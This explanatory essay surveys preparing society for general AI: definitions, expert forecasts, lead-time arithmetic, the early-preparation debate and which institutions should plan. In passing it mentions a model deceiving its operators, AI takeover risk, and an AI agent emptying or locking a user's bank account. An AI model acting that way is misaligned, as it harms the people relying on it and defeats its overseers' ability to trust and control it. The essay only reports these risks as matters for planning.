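# Preparing society for general AI by mid-century: who should plan, and what planning involves

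## General AI and what it means to prepare for it

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Estimates of its arrival range from a few years away to the next century, and some people doubt that it will ever come. If it does, governments, employers, unions, schools and the companies that build AI will have to deal with the consequences, and many of the preparations they could make take years. The practical question is which of them, if any, should start before anyone knows the date, and what they should do first.

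### Definitions, and why a planner should care about them

The usual definition of AGI comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses a somewhat less demanding definition, in which a system only has to match humans and need not be highly autonomous. Neither definition specifies which tasks count or how many make up "most".

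Survey researchers need more precise definitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave AI researchers two definitions in late 2023. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. For both definitions, respondents had to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and were instructed to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

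An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two events should happen close together. The combined answers put them about 70 years apart, with even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The 2016 and 2022 rounds also showed a gap of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One difference is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about labour also followed a series of questions on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may have led people to give later dates. Some respondents may also have read "automation" as adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues read it that way when they write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability (language models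 drafted most of their text, and the researchers checked it), but the questionnaire does not support this reading. The gap therefore cannot be used to estimate how long businesses will take to adopt general AI, and is better evidence of how much a change of wording can affect experts' forecasts.

Even the abbreviation has more than one meaning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses "HLMI" for *human-level* machine intelligence, meaning machines that can collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This definition omits both "every task" and "more cheaply". The last tenth of tasks could be the hardest, in which case the two thresholds are far apart.

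This distinction matters to a labour ministry. By the time machines can do 90% of paid tasks, many workers may already need help, and a ministry that timed its measures to the "every task" date would be late. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of general AI could be dangerous in cyberattacks or biological research, so a security agency that waits for general AI under any definition may be waiting for the wrong event. They also report that participants in crisis exercises in 2024 made dramatically different policy recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

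It is also unclear who gets to decide that general AI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the term as the subject of a dispute that more test results will not settle. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, each use a definition suited to their own plans, and these definitions have different commercial and regulatory consequences. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in a new model, critics and defenders largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes speculation, including from Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore lead to a dispute over whether it applied yet. It would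 be safer for the law to name the specific ability that matters, such as carrying out a multi-week software project without help.

### Three events that may lie years apart

Part of the disagreement about dates comes from people predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues separate three events. First, a system that can do the work exists, probably inside the company that built it. Organisations then put it into products and daily operations. Later, society changes measurably, in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

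It is unclear how long the gaps will be, and there is little historical evidence. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But millions of people can try a product long before any firm reorganises its work around it, so rapid growth in users does not rule out slow economic change. More speculatively, very capable AI might shorten the gaps by helping to organise its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues treat the three events as separate but warn planners not to count on the delays seen in the past.

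Each measure has to be ready for a particular one of these events. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so safeguards have to be in place by the first event. Outsiders may not notice that event, since a company can hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons. That is why the RAND review calls for governments to have trusted access to systems before release. There is more time for job policy, because officials can watch layoffs and wages and respond. They will have less time if machines take over a broad range of office work quickly, and comparable new jobs may then not appear soon enough for retraining to help.

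### What preparation consists of

Preparation means work done before general AI arrives so that institutions can limit its harms and use its benefits. Safety engineers train, test and try to control the AI system itself, while people who prepare work on the society around it. A model that follows its instructions perfectly could still put accountants out of work, and even the best unemployment insurance will not stop a model from deceiving its operators. OpenAI's 2026 statement *Our principles* makes a similar distinction. It says that society and technology need time to develop together, and that the company must also build safe systems and continue its work on technical alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend). The two jobs sometimes overlap, as when developers use a test for dangerous abilities to learn what to fix and governments use it to learn what to prepare for.

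There are roughly five kinds of preparation.

*Expertise and monitoring* means employing people who can judge what AI systems can do and who continue to monitor them. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that do some of this work.

*Contingency plans* set out who will do what in an emergency. Defence planners work out responses to a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want agencies to plan for an early arrival of general AI in the same way.

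*Laws and institutions* are the slowest kind of preparation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper written to inform the European Union's research planning, Glenn (2023) calls for international agreements on the conditions under which AGI should begin, and for a global governance system to enforce them.

*Economic protection* means safeguarding people's incomes. One example is a portable benefit system, in which workers keep their insurance or pension rights when they leave or lose a job.

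*Research* fills gaps in what planners know. Several influential forecasts use the growth of computing power to estimate when general AI will arrive, but according to the RAND review, no independent researchers have systematically tried to reproduce them. A funder could pay a team to rebuild one of these models, look for coding errors, and test how much the estimated date changes under different assumptions.

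### Lead time

The lead time of a measure is the time between deciding on it and having it work. If a measure takes *L* years and has to be ready by the year *T*, the latest safe starting date is *T* − *L*. The trouble is of course that nobody knows *T*. What a planner can ask is how likely a measure is to be ready if work on it starts now, in year *t*, and the answer is the probability that the event comes after *t* + *L*:

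$$P(\text{ready in time}) = P(T > t + L)$$

Some preparations take much longer than others. Glenn wrote in February 2023 that an AGI treaty and a global system to enforce it might take ten, twenty or more years to set up, while some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that the treaty might not be ready in time. Suppose governments begin work on it in 2027 and need twenty years. They would finish in 2047, the year by which researchers in the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving. On that forecast, the treaty has about a 50% chance of being ready in time. Forecasts that put the date in the 2030s lower that chance. If the work takes only ten years, the chance improves on any forecast.

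The right *T* also depends on the policy. For a treaty on dangerous systems, it is the date when such a system first exists. For unemployment insurance, it is the date when large numbers of people start to lose their jobs, which may be much later. Even so, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments cannot leave economic protection until the layoffs begin, because funding larger unemployment payments, expanding retraining programmes and setting up portable benefits takes years of legislative and administrative work. Much of preparation consists of doing these slow steps early. A government that has already passed the law and built the payment system can wait for evidence before deciding to pay, because the remaining steps take little time.

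Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI before 2030, and the RAND review acknowledges that many of the preparations it recommends might not be ready by then. For that timeline, it advises starting immediately and favouring whatever can be done quickly.

### How official attitudes moved

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the release of a science-fiction film to complain in the British newspaper The Independent that almost nobody was preparing for AI. In their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they asked whether humanity would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on" if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They thought this was more or less what was happening with AI, since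 little serious research on the matter went on outside a handful of non-profit institutes. The comparison was about AI that surpasses people and may escape their control, which goes further than general AI as defined above. It also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is not knowing when such AI will arrive.

In its October 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House treated general AI as less urgent. The report defined general AI in cognitive rather than economic terms, as a notional future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that such a system was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about a distant AI far more intelligent than people "should have little impact on current policy".

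The reasoning behind that line was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. People sometimes remember it as a refusal to think about the subject, which is not quite fair. Officials would build the capacity to handle extreme risks by dealing with current security, privacy and safety problems and by funding research on longer-term ones. The report also recommended that a federal subcommittee track AI milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials, and that industry tell the government about milestones likely to come soon. One milestone researchers suggested was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. In the terms used above, the White House recommended expertise, monitoring and research, but denied that general AI should be the main reason for policy.

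Nine years later the US Congress gave the job to named officials. A defence act of December 2025 set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the Secretary of Defense, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Lawfare lists planning for AGI among the committee's tasks. Britain put an AI taskforce at the centre of government in July 2026, but Markson (2026), in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, reports that its remit is to improve public services and raise growth, which is a different task from preparing for general AI.

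### The evidence there is to go on

Nobody can try out a preparation on general AI before general AI exists, so all of the evidence is indirect.

Some of the work on preparing for general AI consists of arguments about the drawbacks of acting early or late. These arguments can show what a person has to believe for an early start to make sense, but not whether those beliefs are true. Forecasts can help test the beliefs about timing, though their direction is more useful than their dates. Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power, the flow of investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as highly robust signals, and rate specific dates and predictions of economic impact as low in robustness. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a particular year.

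Planners can use methods from other fields with disputed futures to compare measures without agreeing on when general AI will arrive, but only across the futures that somebody thought to include. Written scenarios and crisis exercises are good at revealing practical gaps, such as an emergency power that no office holds, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely the emergency is.

Stronger evidence exists, but it is about other things. Historians can check how past preparations for other threats turned out, though general AI may not resemble those threats closely enough for the comparison to hold. Trials of income support and retraining follow real people, but in labour markets where jobs are still available. Records of the bodies that governments, companies and unions have set up so far show who has taken the problem seriously enough to spend money on it, although most of these bodies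 are too new for anyone to say whether they work.

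## Arguments for and against starting before the date is known

People who want governments to start now usually rely on three claims. Being unprepared could do far more harm than preparing too early. Some measures take so long that anyone who waits for proof will finish them too late. And some chances to act will be gone before general AI arrives. A person can accept any one of these claims without the others. For example, someone who doubts that AI will be catastrophic can still think that a slow measure needs an early start.

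### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

Sarma and colleagues set out an argument for starting early that compares the consequences of two mistakes. In the first, very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s while governments are unprepared. Companies deploy systems with dangerous abilities before anyone has built safeguards, regulators improvise, and countries with a more coherent strategy pull ahead. In the second, governments prepare in the 2020s and the technology does not arrive until 2050. They have then paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which are useful anyway, so doing too little looks like much the worse mistake.

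In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. The comparison slightly overstates the case for preparation. Insurers know how often houses burn down, but there are no past arrivals of general AI from which to estimate the risk. An insurance policy also pays out after a fire, while a treaty or retraining scheme may fail when it is needed.

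MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that little would be lost if much of the preparation turned out to be unnecessary. This is plausible for proposals such as training civil servants to use AI or paying a few specialists to study space law, but less so for some of the others. They suggest, for example, that faster progress on algorithms now could spread the period of rapid change over more years and make its peak easier to manage. If they are wrong, faster progress would just bring the danger forward.

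A disaster makes it obvious who failed to prepare, but nobody can count the innovations that a rule discouraged researchers from pursuing. Sarma and colleagues warn that people easily give such diffuse losses too little weight, so the difference in harm between preparing too little and discouraging innovation may be smaller than it looks.

Even a very large gap would only show that governments should prepare at some point. Anyone who argues for starting now also has to explain what governments would lose by waiting.

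### What an early start buys: a worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance that general AI arrives in 2027 to 2029, a 25% chance each for the 2030s and the 2040s, and a 40% chance that it comes later or never. Within each period, every year is equally likely. A government is considering a measure that takes ten years and can start in January 2027 or January 2037.

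| General AI arrives | Probability | Start in 2027 | Start in 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2036 | 27.5% | too late | too late |
| 2037 to 2046 | 25% | in time | too late |
| 2047 or later, or never | 47.5% | in time | in time |

Starting early makes a difference only in the middle row. Each of that row's ten years, three in the 2030s and seven in the 2040s, has a probability of 2.5%, for a total of 25%. If the measure averts a tenth of the loss that general AI would otherwise cause, starting early is worth up to 2.5% of that loss, less whatever delay would save. The 2.5% is an upper limit because a measure started late may still do some good even if it is only half-finished.

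In general, with *T* as the arrival date and *L* as the lead time, the value of starting at *t*₁ instead of *t*₂ is

$$P(t_1 + L \le T < t_2 + L)\cdot a \cdot D - S$$

where *D* is the loss without the measure, *a* is the share of it that the measure averts, and *S* is the saving from delay.

Waiting can save a substantial amount. Suppose the government pays the whole cost of the measure at the start, and drops the plan if general AI arrives before 2037. By waiting, it avoids the cost in 27.5% of cases. Starting early is then worthwhile only if the measure costs less than about 9% of the loss (2.5 divided by 27.5). The true limit is lower, because a government that waits also earns interest on the money and may learn enough by 2037 to design a better measure.

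An early start on a ten-year measure makes most sense to people who give a lot of weight to general AI arriving between 2037 and 2047. Someone who is nearly sure that it will arrive before 2037 has little reason to begin such a measure, and someone who is nearly sure that it will come after 2047 can wait. Shorter timelines are a reason to hurry with quicker measures instead. A three-year measure begun in January 2027 would be too late in only 10% of cases.

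Other parts of the calculation are also more uncertain than the date. Forecasters at least try to estimate when general AI will arrive, but hardly anyone can say how large the loss would be, or whether a given treaty would avert a tenth of it or a thousandth.

### A century of progress in a decade

The loss could be very large if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that, once AI can replace human researchers, the world will probably see a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. They call the rapid growth in AI's total research ability an intelligence explosion. They define AGI as a system that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

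Their argument starts with growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, by their estimate, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold each year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, it accounts for most of the increase.

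Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel hinder one another. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade, or roughly double every year, to produce a century of progress in that time. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even then, research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

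An obvious objection is that research requires more than thinking, since drug trials take years and particle physicists need accelerators. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could keep the average high enough even if some fields stood still, and that a huge supply of AI labour would get far more out of each experiment. To allow for the remaining bottlenecks, they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold. They compare this with a low projection of ten-billion-fold growth, although the conservative scenario in their table comes to ten-million-fold, which is still a thousand times the requirement.

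That margin offers little reassurance if laboratories and clinical trials set the pace, because a further thousandfold increase in AI thinking would then add very little. The calculation's allowance for physical limits is also a guess. The calculation does show that a shortage of AI labour is unlikely to prevent a century of progress in a decade, but it leaves open whether something else would.

To convey what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops the first atomic bomb three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a far riskier course if they had had to decide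 within a day. In this picture technology speeds up but people and institutions do not, as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the problems that would come up in such a decade "grand challenges." One is the risk of AI takeover, which they discuss briefly because others have written so much about it. Another is new weapons. Their examples include engineered pathogens, much larger nuclear arsenals, and insect-sized armed drones, so small that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.

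Several of the challenges concern power. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. A dictator with an army and a civil service of obedient AI systems would not need them, and such a regime could last a very long time. A country or company that reached the resources of the solar system first could turn a short technical lead into a permanent one. Governments would also have to decide what rights, if any, AI systems should have, without knowing whether they are conscious. Cheap, tailored persuasion might make it harder for the public to reason about these issues, although AI could also help people check facts and make better forecasts.

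Much of this is speculative, and many officials will find property rights on asteroids an odd thing to work on. But the argument holds even if some items on the list never become a problem. If progress did speed up tenfold across many fields, it would be surprising if none of the results were dangerous.

### Why not leave the work to later AI systems

If AI becomes good enough at solving problems, governments could concentrate on making it safe and leave everything else to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. They see little point in a large manual search for new drugs if AI will soon search much faster. They would also do little now about molecular manufacturing, which they expect to arrive late in the period of rapid change. For other problems, they give several reasons not to wait.

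Some problems may arise before AI is capable enough to help solve them. For example, a group of politicians or executives could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. More capable systems would come too late to undo this, because the people who had seized power would own them.

Early decisions also set precedents. Governments are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has hardly changed in nearly 60 years, so new ones could still be in force when general AI arrives.

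Some delays, such as those involving treaties, would remain however intelligent machines became. Politicians and chief executives typically stay in their posts for years, so whoever holds office at the start of a period of rapid change will probably still hold it at the end. People also need time to learn the background to the decisions they will face.

Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the AI race, because the winner will no longer have a reason to share. The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Most leaders would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

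Finally, early work can make later help from AI more useful. In early 2025, British and American civil servants who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. If that is still true during a crisis, they will not benefit from the models' advice, however good it is. Governments can change their security and procurement rules before a crisis begins.

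The time lags are the strongest of these reasons, since anyone can look up how long a term of office lasts. The claim that some problems will come before the help depends on the order of future inventions, which nobody knows. The proposed bargain between the United States and China has a weakness, because the winner would have no reason to keep the promise either. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging, and hope that AI could help. A country that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning will also find the bargain much less attractive.

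### What early action could cost

The simplest objection is that a government that devotes money and skilled people to a speculative future has fewer resources for present problems, or for putting AI to good use. The usual reply, which Sarma and colleagues also give, is to choose measures that are worth having anyway, such as expertise and monitoring. This reply works less well for measures with no present use, such as rules for missions to other stars.

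Early rules may also favour large companies, which can afford a compliance department when a start-up may not be able to. Rules that discourage people from releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, could leave a few firms in control of the technology. But these are objections to particular rules, and sometimes a lack of rules slows the adoption of a technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of small drones in the United States. The law on them was unclear until the aviation regulator issued rules in 2016, after which the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

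A deeper difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they do not know enough about its effects to say how. By the time they know, businesses, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Rules written early may miss important distinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a law might label all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk", although some decide claims and others only read text off scanned forms. The AI industry has also split into companies that build general models and those that build products on top of them, so a rule that ignores the difference could hold the wrong company responsible. On the other hand, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that early decisions about technical protocols and legal liability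 still shape the internet.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Some early mistakes can be corrected. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages. After a long fight, courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A testing laboratory can change what it tests from one month to the next, while a licensing system is harder to change because officials and companies soon depend on it. The dilemma is therefore a much better argument against early licensing than against early testing.

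Another objection is that the formula above can justify almost any amount of spending if the outcome is terrible enough to make *D* very large. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some people count human extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which pushes *D* towards infinity and makes the result absurd.

There are two answers to this. First, the case for an early start need not depend on a remote possibility, since the relevant chance in the example is 25%. Second, a planner can fix a budget and then compare measures against the same loss. *D* then cancels out, and the planner compares how much of the loss each measure is likely to avert for its cost. To decide how large the budget should be, a government still has to weigh general AI against pandemics and its other concerns.

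### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about how fast AI will affect society. The two Princeton University computer scientists expect new abilities to take decades to have their effects, as electricity and the internet did, because each step along the way has its own speed limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that learned by practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but this took more than two decades because nobody could let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. Many organisations also run on knowledge that no one has written down, so AI has to learn it separately in each place. And as machines take over a task, its price falls and people move on to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect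 the tasks that are economically valuable to keep changing, and think it implausible that AI will automate a large part of the economy all at once.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, there is more time for measures on jobs and incomes, but not for dealing with attackers, who, they acknowledge, do not have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. Their confidence about cyberattacks and biological weapons is based on a different argument, that defenders can also use AI and can strengthen the systems attackers would target.

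They also reject calculations like the worked example. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for the risks of AI, so the numbers are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to take 2.5% seriously as an estimate. But governments still have to make a judgement, because a government that waits until 2037 is also betting on when general AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

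In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a form of early preparation they call resilience, meaning action taken before a shock so that society can limit the damage. They want governments to protect the free press and fair labour markets, hire technical experts, fund research on risks, build early warning systems, and protect whistleblowers. They expect these measures to help however AI develops. They are much more critical of attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences or a ban on open models. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and leave everyone exposed if the one barrier fails.

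The two sides disagree more about which measures to start with than about whether to start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want more expertise in government and broad access to advanced AI. The conflict is mainly over measures that would help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting competition and open models would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared, but they still recommend doing it, cautiously, and being ready to change course.

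The sharpest disagreement is about whether AI will soon take over the work of improving AI. In a reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement that produces models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's limits no longer apply. Slow adoption elsewhere might not prevent this, since the companies that build AI can use it in their own research immediately. Fist and Khan take a position in between in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are less sure how much it would speed up AI's abilities. They still think this uncertainty allows for some preparatory policy.

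The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about danger. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary regulation, including limits on what companies may sell. They replied in May 2026 that such limits could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that governments would then need ever more intrusive controls to keep up. They also conceded that their own plan, resilience, requires many agencies to pass laws, spend money and work together, and that the US government has so far done little of this, even where both camps agree on what it should do.

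Since then, the two have given more attention to the possibility that they are wrong about speed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, and write that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change". The original essay had said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions.

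In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. A different result would weaken the case for their most contested recommendation, promoting open models. That recommendation is also one of the hardest to reverse, because even if a government stops encouraging new releases, nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded.

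## Which groups have reason to plan now

A group has more reason to start early the longer its measures take and the more harm a delay would do. Both differ greatly between groups. A finance ministry may need years to change the tax system, while a family can open a savings account in an afternoon.

### Four tests

Four questions help to sort the groups:

- Does the group's contribution have a long lead time?
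- Does the group hold authority or information that others lack?
- Would its failure be hard to reverse?
- Can it act usefully without knowing when general AI will arrive?

A group can have reason to plan now without answering yes to all four questions. If it can do nothing useful until the date is known, it has no reason to start, however slow its work is. If it has no special authority or information, it can often rely on others. A long lead time and the risk of irreversible failure are both reasons not to wait, and either may be enough.

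The lead times in this table are rough judgements about how long comparable work takes, not measurements.

| Group | Main task | Lead time | Reason it might wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central governments | Emergency powers, tax changes and benefit systems | Months for a plan, up to ten years for laws and systems | Present problems are more certain |
| Armed forces | Defences against attackers who use AI | Months for plans, ten years or more for major equipment | Equipment bought early may be obsolete |
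| Regulators | Staff who can test advanced models, and access to the models | Two to five years | Early rules may not fit later systems |
| Frontier developers | Evidence about their own systems, and safeguards | Months to two years | Competitors may not do the same |
| Research funders | Independent testing and forecasting | One to five years | Events may overtake the research |
| Universities | Specialists and independent research | Three to eight years | Nobody knows which skills will last |
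| Employers and unions | Agreements on retraining and redeployment | One to three years | Changes at work will show who needs help |
| Schools | Teacher training and a revised curriculum | Five to fifteen years | It is unclear what to teach instead |
| Local authorities | Emergency plans that work without AI | One to three years | Existing plans cover many of the effects |
| Households | Savings and fallback arrangements | Days to years | Few useful steps are specific to general AI |

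Central governments have the strongest reason to plan now. In *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, a plan for Canada from the non-profit AIGS Canada, Tessari L'Allié (2025) points out that national governments still have the authority to act for the public and the legal and military means to do so. Much of their work is also slow. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock assume that governments will need years to build institutions that can govern very powerful AI, and so cannot wait until it exists. The same applies to regulators, although they usually need a new legal mandate before they can do much.

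Armed forces can prepare without settling when general AI will arrive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter enemies' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is not intended to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

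Frontier developers have reason to plan now mainly because they have information that nobody else has. Lead time matters less for them, since they could do much of their part quickly. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best evidence of how much AI already contributes to AI research is in the companies' internal productivity figures and records of code changes, which outsiders cannot see. A company could start recording this data in a standard format now. It may be reluctant to do this alone for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation, so the RAND researchers suggest an industry agreement or a government-run system for sharing the data.

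Research funders have reason to plan now because leading benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models, often become too easy within two years. Sarma and colleagues therefore want steady funding for independent testing instead of one-off grants. Universities train the people who would do this testing, and a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until the early 2030s.

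Employers and unions can wait for more evidence, because they will see changes in their own workplaces before a ministry sees them in national statistics. Negotiating early still has some advantage, because a redeployment agreement is probably easier to reach before anyone knows whose jobs are at risk.

Schools are the hardest case. A child who starts school at five in 2027 will turn 18 in 2040 and cannot repeat those years. In *The US Government Has Been Advised to Be Prepared for AGI*, Bauschard argues that RAND's advice to the US government to prepare also applies to schools, and expects AI tutors to diagnose each pupil's misconceptions as they arise. But a school that replaces one subject with another has to guess which will be useful, whereas a government can hire AI experts without knowing what general AI will do. Training teachers to use and question AI is a safer start than rewriting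 the curriculum around a forecast.

### Why households and small firms need something more general

A household has no special authority or information, and nobody can tell it which occupations general AI will not affect. A plan built around general AI could do harm, for example if someone leaves a good job because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Savings and low debts help in a recession or an illness as well as in a job loss caused by AI.

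Most of the advice for individuals in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, is of this general kind. Jackson expects accidents involving AI to become a normal part of life, with or without general AI, and advises people to check important medical, legal or financial answers with someone they trust. Jackson also advises anyone who lets an AI agent (a system that can act on its user's behalf) manage their money to keep a second account that the agent cannot reach, so they can still pay their bills if the agent empties or locks the first.

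Small firms can take similar steps without knowing when general AI will arrive. In *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) suggest that they begin by naming an executive responsible for AI, listing where the firm uses it, sorting those uses by risk, and making sure a person can override the AI in important decisions. Jackson also suggests simple technical limits, such as a maximum number of orders per hour, to reduce the damage if an agent mistakenly orders thousands of parts.

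General resilience has limits, though. A careful firm can still suffer because a supplier was careless, and Jackson notes that this can discourage firms from spending on protection. A household's savings may last for months, but they will not replace a career. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves the way things were, and adapting, which may mean changing them. Savings are mostly a way of coping. If an occupation disappears for good, its former workers will need income support and new work on a scale that only governments and large employers can organise.

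Families have a reason to think about general AI now if they are making decisions that will affect them for decades, such as taking on a large mortgage or starting long professional training. The sensible precaution is the usual one of checking that they could still manage if their income fell.

### Who should deal with which harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into two kinds of measures. The first kind changes which AI abilities exist or who can get them. The second, adaptation, reduces the harm expected from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent.

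They think adaptation will become more important because controlling AI at its source will become harder. The computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Users can also remove some safeguards cheaply. Restrictions can block legitimate users too, since one that stops a terrorist from learning virology may also stop a medical student.

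In their account, harm develops in steps. A developer creates an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive.
- *Defence* makes the use less likely to succeed, or limits the initial harm.
- *Remedy* reduces the damage that follows.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's employees, hoping to steal its designs. As avoidance, the company can make staff names and contact details harder to find. As defence, it can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few employees open secret files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files learns less from them.

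For larger threats, different groups are responsible for different steps. To prepare for a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, diplomats can negotiate agreements on catching and prosecuting attackers, grid operators can use AI to find and repair weaknesses, and cities can rehearse restarting the power supply. Anyone planning for such an attack can check for steps that nobody has taken on.

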